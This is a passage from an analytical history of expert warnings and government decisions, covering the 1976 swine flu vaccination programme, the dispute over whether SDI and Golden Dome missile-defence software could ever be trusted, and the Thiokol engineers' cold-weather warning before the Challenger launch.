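Goldfield attacked the plan at a meeting of state health officials on 2 April and repeated his criticism on television. He said about 15 per cent of the population would suffer a "disability reaction" to the vaccine. A senior epidemiologist told him he had some good points but was wrong to go public once the government had decided. Alexander wrote privately to Sencer. He recommended "some hesitation" before injections began and suggested holding them back unless there was another outbreak.

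By late June the case for waiting was stronger. No new outbreak had appeared, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. In trials on children, a single dose of one form of the vaccine gave many of them sore arms or fevers, and a single dose of the other did not make them immune. The plan was for one dose per person, and there was not enough vaccine for two.

Sabin now changed his position. At a meeting of government advisers in Bethesda, Maryland, he proposed stockpiling the vaccine and training local brigades of volunteers, including high school students, to give it. If swine flu reappeared, the brigades would vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two. He pointed out that children had been the main spreaders of earlier pandemics, so a programme that left them out would do less to stop the virus.

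Sencer and his deputy William Foege replied that the virus would spread too fast. Air travel could carry a pandemic strain across the country in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two to three months, and each person would need another two weeks to become immune. State officials added that their plans had gone too far to change. Salk preferred to vaccinate people instead of storing the vaccine in warehouses, and a clear majority agreed with him.

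Neustadt and Fineberg found weak assumptions in the CDC's short study of stockpiling, for example that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and that the states would have to recruit and train many of the workers after an outbreak began. One state health commissioner said he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks.

The later programme partly supports Sencer's objection. In the second week of November, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people, the highest weekly figure in Neustadt and Fineberg's account. At that rate, using the 146 million doses that manufacturers had promised by January would have taken about 23 weeks. An actual epidemic would have brought out more volunteers and patients, so Sabin's brigades might have done much better. But the same rate is also a problem for Sencer's own plan, which would have started on 1 October and not finished until March, at the end of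 the flu season.

### The insurers withdraw

A few days after the Bethesda meeting, an insurance trade association told health officials that no company would insure the vaccine's manufacturers after 30 June. The manufacturers then refused to bottle it. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who developed polio after receiving a vaccine, because the manufacturer had not adequately warned of the risk. The insurers were less worried about such awards than about the cost of defending a huge number of lawsuits, including baseless ones. They had no special evidence that the vaccine was dangerous, but they could not estimate what covering it would cost.

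Ford met his health officials again on 19 July and asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford decided to continue the vaccination programme.

Congress was reluctant to help drug and insurance companies until early August, when an unexplained disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was considered a possible cause for several days, until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. Congress passed a liability bill anyway, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Anyone injured by the vaccine would now have to claim against the federal government, which could sue a negligent manufacturer. The law freed the companies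 from the cost of fighting baseless claims, and the insurers kept $8.5 million in premiums for covering negligence.

### The dismissal of J. Anthony Morris

J. Anthony Morris was a vaccine researcher at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licensed the vaccine. He said there was no reliable evidence that flu vaccines worked and that the government relied too much on manufacturers' claims. He also said the swine flu programme would probably fail and might be very dangerous. The FDA dismissed him on 16 July 1976.

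The Harvard Crimson's *Flu Flop* presents the dismissal as a response to this criticism. Morris's superior asked a panel of vaccine experts, many of whom Morris had criticised, to judge his research. The panel found most of his experiments irrelevant or "poorly designed and implemented". The superior tried to have Morris dismissed for "insubordination" and "inefficiency". An independent hearing examiner thought the offences minor and recommended a suspension of at most five days, but the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, overruled the examiner.

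The dispute began well before the swine flu programme. The obituary *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) recounts that in the early 1970s Morris and his lawyer listed what they called blunders in the testing and licensing of vaccines. A senator published the list, and a federal panel found "only a few minor irregularities" and no risk to the public. The panel also found serious personnel problems in Morris's bureau. The disciplinary case against him was already under way in 1976, and according to his lawyer the charges included returning library books late. The obituary dates his forced retirement to 1980.

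Swine flu therefore cannot fully explain why the FDA wanted Morris to leave, and the panel may have been right about his experiments. But the commissioner imposed a far heavier penalty than the examiner recommended, in the month when the programme was struggling for support in Congress. Other FDA scientists could reasonably have concluded that criticism was risky. Outside critics had less to fear. Officials ignored Alexander and resented Sabin, but could not dismiss either from his main job.

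### Forty million vaccinations

Clinics gave the first injections on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination while laboratories tested the vaccine, which turned out to be sound. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day. If a million people of that age received a harmless vaccine, 100 to 120 of them would die within a day by coincidence. Millar gave these figures only after the deaths had alarmed the public.

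In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome after a flu injection. The syndrome is a nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's monitoring of side effects, had expected some neurological complications and thought this syndrome was likely to be one of them, but did not know how common it would be. Nobody had told Ford that such complications were expected. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 recent cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated in the month before they fell ill.

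Officials decided they could not ask people to consent to a risk they were unable to describe. On 16 December, with Ford's agreement, they suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine in 11 weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. During that time the country had only one known case of swine flu that could not be traced directly to pigs. In January the CDC's advisers estimated that 1 vaccinated person in 105,000 developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, 11 times the rate among the unvaccinated. That implies about 350 extra cases among 40 million people. The estimated risk of death was 1 in 2 million, or about 20 deaths. The vaccine could have saved many times that number of people in a severe pandemic, but none occurred, so it had almost no benefit to offset the harm.

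### The diagnosis and the defence

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977 and soon replaced Sencer, commissioned the study by Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard. They rejected the popular explanation that Ford had acted to win votes. In their view, the specialists were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and several had reasons of their own to welcome the programme. Cooper, for instance, wanted the public to take more interest in preventive medicine. Neustadt and Fineberg also thought that health officials had pushed their political superiors into deciding more than they needed to, without preparing them to reconsider.

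Neustadt and Fineberg's main remedy was to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced what would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Asking experts for probabilities would also have shown where they disagreed and why, but Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give any. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that it was reasonable to start manufacturing at the first hint of a killer virus, but a mistake to vaccinate everyone without clearer evidence of danger.

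Sencer defended the programme thirty years later. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argued that a government facing a threat to life should risk doing too much rather than too little. The programme cost $137 million, while the possible cost of a pandemic was "inestimable but astronomical", and waiting for the virus to spread might have left too little time to respond. Ford similarly told Neustadt and Fineberg in an interview, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

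Sencer and Millar conceded that Ford's prominent role had been a mistake, because it made the programme look political. They also accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak was "worthy of serious question and debate". Their account of the comparison with the 1918 pandemic was less convincing. They recalled that the CDC had deliberately played it down, and they blamed a member of Mathews's staff for raising it with the White House. But the second fact listed in Sencer's memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19.

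Their argument about overreaction justifies buying the vaccine, which Sabin and Alexander also supported. It does not show that vaccinating people at once was better than storing the vaccine, because it counts only the money lost if no pandemic came. Reuel Stallones, a CDC adviser, reasoned similarly in March that public health would suffer only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. But the programme harmed public health even though no pandemic came. In addition to the cases of paralysis, there was a rise in measles, which a CDC official blamed on the programme because it had taken staff and money from other work. Neustadt and Fineberg expected the public to be slower to believe the CDC's next warning.

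### Why people remember the correct warnings

A government that acts on a warning usually cannot tell whether the warning was a false alarm, because a successful precaution and an unnecessary one both end with nothing happening. Swine flu was an unusually clear false alarm, because the virus did not spread even though nobody outside trials was vaccinated until October and most Americans never were.

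People tend to misjudge earlier warnings once they know how events turned out. In early 1977 The Harvard Crimson said the chance of an epidemic had always been "extremely small", although most of the CDC's advisers had put it at 2 to 20 per cent. Hindsight also makes the critics look more accurate than they were. Goldfield was right that the programme should wait, but his estimate that 15 per cent of people would suffer a disability reaction was far too high, unless he was including sore arms and fevers.

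Lists of ignored warnings have a similar fault, because they usually start from disasters. Suppose experts give 100 warnings and 10 are correct. The government cannot tell which, so it heeds 40, of which 4 are correct, and overrides 60, of which 6 are correct.

| | Correct warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Government heeds the warning | 4 disasters prevented | 36 unnecessary precautions |
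| Government overrides the warning | 6 disasters | 54 harmless overrides |

Ninety per cent of the warnings were false alarms, and 54 of the 60 overrides did no harm. An observer who studies only the disasters sees the other six overrides, in which the experts were right, and wrongly concludes that such warnings are always correct and that overriding them always ends badly. The observer also misses the four disasters that the government prevented, and so gives it no credit for them.

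A government can still be right to heed warnings that are usually wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 warnings are correct, that heeding a warning causes a loss of 1 unit, and that a disaster causes a loss of 50. Heeding all the warnings causes a loss of 100 units and overriding them all causes a loss of 500, so the government should heed every one. If a disaster causes a loss of only 5 units, overriding them all causes a loss of 50, and heeding them is the worse policy. The observer, who believes that every warning is correct, would advise heeding them in both cases.

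Even a government with very good judgement would look bad on a list of disasters that followed ignored warnings. If it heeded eight out of ten correct warnings, two disasters would still occur, and investigators would find an ignored warning before each. To judge its record fairly, they would need a list of all the warnings it received, with the probabilities that experts gave before anyone knew the outcome. The advisers who met on 10 March 1976 could have contributed to that record, but they did not share their estimates.

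## Missile defence and the software objection, from 1983 to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, was a research programme on sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. A computer scientist whom the Pentagon had hired to help raised one of the most serious objections, arguing that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software.

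### What the computers had to do

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the programme's own computing advisers, divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the rocket burns for several minutes and is easy to see and hit. It then releases a "bus" that drops about ten warheads, and perhaps decoys, each on a slightly different path. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the air separates the heavy warheads from the light decoys, but the defence may have only 40 seconds left.

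Destroying a missile in the boost phase removes all ten of its warheads, but few weapons would be in the right place to do it. The advisers assumed that a weapon in low orbit would have a range of about 2,000 kilometres, which covers roughly 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one area, only about one orbiting weapon in 40 could fire at them as they rose. A thousand missiles would release 10,000 warheads, along with decoys, for the rest of the defence to deal with.

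The software would have to detect the launches, calculate thousands of paths, pick out the decoys and assign a weapon to each remaining target. It would then have to aim the weapons, check which targets had survived and assign new weapons to those. All of this would have to work on the first attempt, with little time for people to intervene, even if the enemy was destroying the satellites that carried the computers.

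### Parnas's argument

David Parnas had studied software for more than 20 years, including eight working on programs for military aircraft. In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the programme, appointed him to its computing panel at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June, after one meeting, and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. The letter, quoted in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), urged scientists to tell the President that "we have no technological magic" that would accomplish the task.

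Parnas's essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), begin by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can assume that it will hold 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in stress. Engineers cannot make the same assumption about software, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different path. A program that depends on 300 yes-or-no conditions has 2^300 possible combinations, about 2 × 10^90, and testers can try only a minute fraction of them. Computer chips also have many states, but engineers build them from copies of small circuits that they can test completely, and programs rarely contain that kind of repetition.

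Most software works well enough because programmers correct it in use. Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft". The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas argued that missile defence would not allow such corrections at any stage.

First, nobody could know the requirements. A tracking program depends on assumptions about how its targets move and how decoys differ from warheads. The Soviet Union would decide both, and could change them on the day of the attack. Programmers might follow the Pentagon's specification exactly and still produce a system unsuited to the actual attack.

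Second, nobody could test the software realistically without a nuclear attack. Even minor changes to an aircraft's software go through ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, and faults still appear in combat.

Third, nobody could repair the software while it was in use, because the war might be over in half an hour. The program would also have to meet strict deadlines, even though nobody could know beforehand how many targets there would be or which computers would survive.

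Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work, but nobody would know how likely it was to fail until the country depended on it. He therefore placed the burden of proof on the sponsors and argued that they could never meet it.

Parnas also considered the techniques that optimists hoped would help. Much AI work in 1985 consisted of rules copied from human experts, and he pointed out that there might be no human experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight. Mathematicians could prove small programs correct, but every proof he had seen covered fewer than 500 lines. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of draft notes by a supporter, objected that "no law of computer science" prevented even the most complex programs from being verified. AI and proof tools have since advanced so far that much of what Parnas wrote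 about their limits is out of date. His point about requirements has lasted better, because a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification describes the enemy's decoys correctly.

### The Eastport reply

The remaining members of the panel became the Eastport Study Group. One of them, Charles Seitz of Caltech, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that he was not convinced the system was "either feasible or infeasible". By December the group had decided that the software was achievable with technology that could exist "within the next several years", provided that the Pentagon changed the design.

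The panel criticised contractors for planning the sensors and weapons first and adding the software afterwards, as if it were a minor item at less than 5 per cent of the cost. It proposed small "battle groups" of satellites that would mostly act on their own, under a central command that made only the largest decisions. Two battle groups might then waste shots on the same missile, but the panel found that tight coordination to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20 per cent and would cause many of the reliability and testing problems, so it seemed better to do without it.

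The Eastport Study Group accepted that nobody could test the whole system short of war, but said the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If single missiles have hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 missiles, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. Planners could make the same inference about a defence made of nearly independent parts. Simulations could test the software against large numbers of imagined battles, and operators could feed simulated attacks into the system once it was in orbit.

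That December, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). He had already explained why in his essays. Systems survive the loss of parts when failures are independent and predictable from experience, and when there is spare capacity and no strict deadline. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions. Suppose 100 battle groups each have a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the defence will usually lose no more than one or two. But if they all run the same program and meet the same unexpected decoy, there may be a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100. Testing a single group cannot show which of these cases applies.

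At the same hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the defence to the American telephone network, which was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that the network had been in heavy use for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the dispute, describes Parnas as saying "We can't test it" and Seitz as replying "We can build it". Bowyer judges Parnas's technical argument essentially correct, which seems right for the task Reagan set. The Eastport design would have made the software simpler and some faults easier to find, but it did not supply the missing knowledge of the enemy's tactics. Whether that mattered depended on how well the defence had to work, and the panel had no authority to set that standard. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, told critics that their report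 covered only technical and management questions and that it was not their job to propose national policy.

### The reports of 1987 and 1988

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a 424-page study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams that could in principle hit a rising missile almost instantly. In its summary in The Scientist's *APS*, the study group estimated that every existing candidate needed power and beam quality to improve by "two or more orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. According to the summary in Physics Today (1987), it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to determine whether such weapons could work.

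Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos answered with a 70-page paper the next month, and he later debated two physicists from the study in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). But for its first system, SDIO was already turning to a simpler weapon, a small rocket that destroys its target by colliding with it. The physicists' finding therefore did little to stop the plan officials now wanted to pursue.

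Congress had asked its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine that plan, and specifically its software. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel. The office's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance and "significant" as large enough to take seriously, but gave no figure for the probability. It also questioned whether the system could pass even the more realistic tests possible in peacetime. It agreed with Parnas about the telephone network, noting that such systems had become dependable only after long use and much modification.

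The first system would have had hundreds of satellites carrying about ten interceptor rockets each, and thousands more rockets on the ground. The office thought the system might be ready between 1995 and 2000 on optimistic assumptions. It might stop "a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads, depending on the Soviet response.

SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had fielded other systems without complete testing, including the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence. Both precedents are real, but the office thought Aegis differed significantly from a full-scale missile defence, and Minuteman missiles can fail one at a time.

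Readers outside government could not judge the whole study. The office delivered a classified version in August 1987, but the Defense Department blocked publication of the three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the defence. The office complained that the chapters would have told adversaries nothing new and that withholding them stifled public debate. President Truman's ban on discussing the hydrogen bomb had similarly kept more than half of the argument from the public.

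### Why the programme continued

Officials could accept much of Parnas's case without stopping the programme, because SDI was officially research. Commander James Offutt, who helped run its computing work, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable enough. The purpose of the research was to find better methods, and he expected simulation to provide realistic tests. Doubt about feasibility had helped the hydrogen bomb's supporters in the same way. But an experiment could show whether that bomb exploded, whereas on Parnas's argument none could show that a missile defence would work in a real attack.

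Officials also changed what the system was for. SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that neither it nor Reagan had ever sought a leakproof shield. The first phase was now meant to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve. A second phase would protect many military targets, and only a third would "eliminate the threat" of ballistic missiles. The smaller goal was a fair answer to Parnas, since a partial defence needs less reliable software. But OTA noted that many people still believed the aim was to protect the whole population, and Parnas thought public support for the spending depended on that hope.

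Under the phased plan, SDIO also thought the country could commit to the first phase before it fully understood the later ones. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the first phase would lose value as Soviet missiles improved. Building it early therefore made sense only if the government was confident about the later phases, was content with a temporary defence, or expected the Soviet Union to agree to cuts.

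Scientists said that an informed choice would take at least a decade of research, but some of SDI's political supporters feared that the programme would not survive that long without something to deploy. In a letter to Reagan, conservative members of Congress including Dan Quayle and Jack Kemp wrote that ten more years of feasibility studies were "not politically sustainable" (American Institute of Physics, 1987). Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, endorsed their position.

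Many people had a financial reason to keep the programme going. SDIO hoped in 1985 to spend $33 billion over six years, though Congress regularly gave it less than it requested. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* reported that the programme was spending about $4 billion a year by 1988 and put the cost of building a defence in the hundreds of billions. Parnas wrote that every member of his old panel stood to profit if the programme continued. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI "isn't real" but told him it was good for their laboratory or company.

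Parnas's account relies on his memories of private conversations, and a well-paid adviser can still be correct. He also admitted that he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once, but that this had not happened. Still, his account explains how a programme can keep the support of experts who doubt its stated purpose. They may think the research is worth doing whatever happens to the shield, and the Office of Technology Assessment found broad agreement that significant parts of the research were in the national interest.

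SDI was also useful against the Soviet Union before it produced any weapon. SDIO hoped that the prospect of better defences would persuade Moscow to accept joint cuts in missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, so if SDI was a bargaining chip, he did not trade it even for the best offer he received. Bowyer reports that some of Reagan's admirers argue instead that the effort to respond to SDI helped to break the Soviet Union, but the Soviet economy had many other troubles, and the effect of this one is hard to separate from the rest. In either case, SDI would put less pressure on Moscow if the US government admitted that it might not work, so officials had a reason to play down their engineers' doubts.

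### The case for an imperfect defence

SDIO's best argument was that a defence could prevent a war even if it stopped only some warheads. Its plan, called adaptive preferential defence, was to save the targets that needed the fewest interceptors. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, such as missile silos, with one warhead aimed at each of half the targets and three at each of the rest. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss, and a single warhead destroys any target it reaches.

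| How the defence assigns its interceptors | Survivors among the 500 targets facing one warhead | Survivors among the 500 targets facing three | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 250 | about 62 | about 312 |
| Easiest targets first | 500 | 166 | 666 |

Both methods stop half the warheads, but the second saves two thirds of the targets. An attacker who hoped to destroy America's missiles on the ground would have to expect retaliation from hundreds of them.

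This argument can survive unreliable software. Suppose that Soviet planners put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 30 per cent. An American president could not rely on such a defence to protect cities, but a Soviet leader considering a surprise attack would still face a 70 per cent chance that most of the silos would survive, which ought to be more than enough to deter the attack. Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's Defense Secretary, argued in 2001 that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice.

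The argument is sound for defending missile silos, because a country that keeps two thirds of them can still retaliate. It does not extend to cities, since losing a third of them would be a catastrophe. The method also requires computers to tell warheads from decoys and predict where each warhead will land, so it depends on the software that Parnas distrusted.

If the Soviet Union responded by adding 1,000 warheads, so that each of the 1,000 targets faced three, the same defence would save only 333 targets. Saving 666 again would take about 1,000 more interceptors. The defender therefore has the advantage only if an interceptor costs less than a warhead, and SDIO had accepted a version of this test, known as the Nitze criteria. Parnas expected the competition to produce more nuclear weapons, because a country that could not trust its shield would keep its missiles, and its enemy would build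 more in case the shield worked.

### Golden Dome

The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, after the programme had cost about $30 billion and put no weapons in orbit. Later governments built a smaller defence, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. President Donald Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025, when he ordered a defence of the whole country against attacks by major powers as well as smaller states, including interceptors in orbit.

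In May 2025 Trump announced a design for the Golden Dome missile defence system, which he said would complete Reagan's work. He said it would cost $175 billion, be operational before his term ended in January 2029 and have a success rate close to 100 per cent. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had spent years retreating from a similar promise. Congress provided about $25 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025.

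The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Those figures were for a system that could stop one or two North Korean missiles, a far smaller task than the one Trump had described.

The American Physical Society returned to the subject in 2025 with a report on defending the United States against long-range missiles. This report also considered an attack by North Korea rather than Russia or China. It estimated that a defence would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, or 1,600 per missile, to try to stop ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession. The number is so large because most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, the same problem as in 1985, and because solid-fuelled missiles burn out quickly. Cheaper rockets have reduced the cost of launching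 each interceptor but not the number needed. The physicists expected many of the hardest problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

Experience with shorter-range defences supports both sides of the software dispute. Israeli and American systems have shot down many real missiles, so complex defensive software can work in war. But it has improved through use and repair, as Parnas described. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A small timing error had grown over 100 hours of continuous running. The corrected software reached the base the next day, but a large nuclear attack would leave no time to install a correction.

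The Pentagon expects AI to do some of the work of missile defence. SHIELD, the Missile Defense Agency's umbrella contract for Golden Dome and related projects, has a ceiling of $151 billion. The agency encourages companies working under it to use AI and machine learning where they can, in line with the Pentagon's 2026 strategy of adopting AI quickly across the armed forces. Machine learning could help to sort warheads from decoys and match interceptors to targets faster than any human crew. But it has to be trained on examples, and most examples of a large Russian or Chinese attack would have to come from simulations and intelligence reports. The attacker could also change the decoys after training.

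## The space shuttle Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because it would be too cold. Their managers withdrew the advice that night. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Unlike critics of the hydrogen bomb and missile defence, who had opposed whole programmes, the Thiokol engineers objected only to using one part in cold weather, and NASA could have met their objection by waiting for a warmer day.

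### The joint and its seals

The shuttle rose on two boosters, steel tubes full of solid fuel. Thiokol shipped each booster in four sections, which crews at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked on end and connected at three "field joints". At each field joint, the lower rim of one section fitted into a groove around the top of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in, and a layer of putty protected them from the heat.

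The rings had to move to seal the joint. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty and the air behind it, forcing the first ring into the gap between the steel surfaces. The second ring was a backup. Thiokol's designers had calculated that pressure would close the gap, but in a 1977 test the joint bent open instead. The gap took about 0.6 seconds to reach its full width, and the rubber had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal. If it was too slow, hot gas could blow past the first ring and burn part of it away, and by then the metal might have moved away from the second ring too.

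Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". In 1986 the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, reported laboratory tests in which tightly squeezed rings did not reliably seal without leaking below 55°F (13°C). The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28°F (−2°C).

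### Nine years of warnings

The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters for NASA. After the 1977 test, a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged. In a memo he drafted the following January, he warned that a poor seal could lead to "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo. Thiokol considered the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". At this stage NASA's engineers were criticising the joint and the contractor was defending it, the opposite of what happened in 1986.

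Hot gas first damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, and listed the joint among the parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules did not allow such a part to fly without a backup, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver recalled that people in the programme thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

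Officials kept the shuttle flying by setting limits on how much damage to the rings they would accept. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall therefore recorded in 1984 that erosion was no reason to stop launches. Later, when gas had burned a third of the way to the centre of a ring, officials cited a test in which a ring failed only when the cut reached the centre, and claimed a "safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. The rings were not designed to burn, and Feynman compared them to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety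 factor, even if it is still standing.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Afterwards Boisjoly found jet-black grease between the rings. In one joint it extended along nearly a third of the circumference. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, to make sure management was "fully aware of the seriousness" of the problem. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he called flying without fear of failure a "mistakenly accepted position".

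That month NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the fault. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six consecutive flights. The two most senior officials in the launch chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The teleconference of 27 January

Crosswinds had stopped a launch attempt that day, and NASA rescheduled the launch for the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. In a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. At 8:45 a larger group of 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a second call to go through the engineers' charts, some of them handwritten.

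Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the rings enough for gas to get past both of them. He told the Rogers Commission that when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he could not, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had leaked soot with its seals at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the flight at 53°F had leaked much more. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any shuttle had flown.

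Mulloy rejected the reasoning. He thought Thiokol was creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah.

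The discussion lasted about 30 minutes. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

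The managers reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as it ever had and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. But in 1982 Marshall had stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup. When the call resumed at 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle work, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

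Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing with the NASA managers. He told them that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, and Mulloy warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but neither man mentioned the seals. Mulloy later said that the seals were a matter for his level and that he considered the matter resolved. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

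### What the engineers had to prove

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he had not noticed the reversal until days later. Feynman raised the difficulty of proving this with Boisjoly at the hearing. The engineers could not have proved that cold joints always fail, because five of Challenger's six field joints held. At best they could have shown that the chance of failure was too high, but nobody had specified what chance was acceptable.

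Another contractor, Rockwell, faced the same demand the next morning. It had built the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew) and worried that ice from the launch tower might break off and strike the craft's heat-resistant tiles. Its representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich, NASA's shuttle programme manager, took this as a reservation rather than an objection. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous but criticised NASA for apparently expecting the company to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

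Thiokol's engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. The argument that night turned on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission plotted those flights alone, and then again alongside the flights that had no damage. Sorting its data by temperature gives this result for the field joints on the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered:

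| Seal temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged field-joint seals |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

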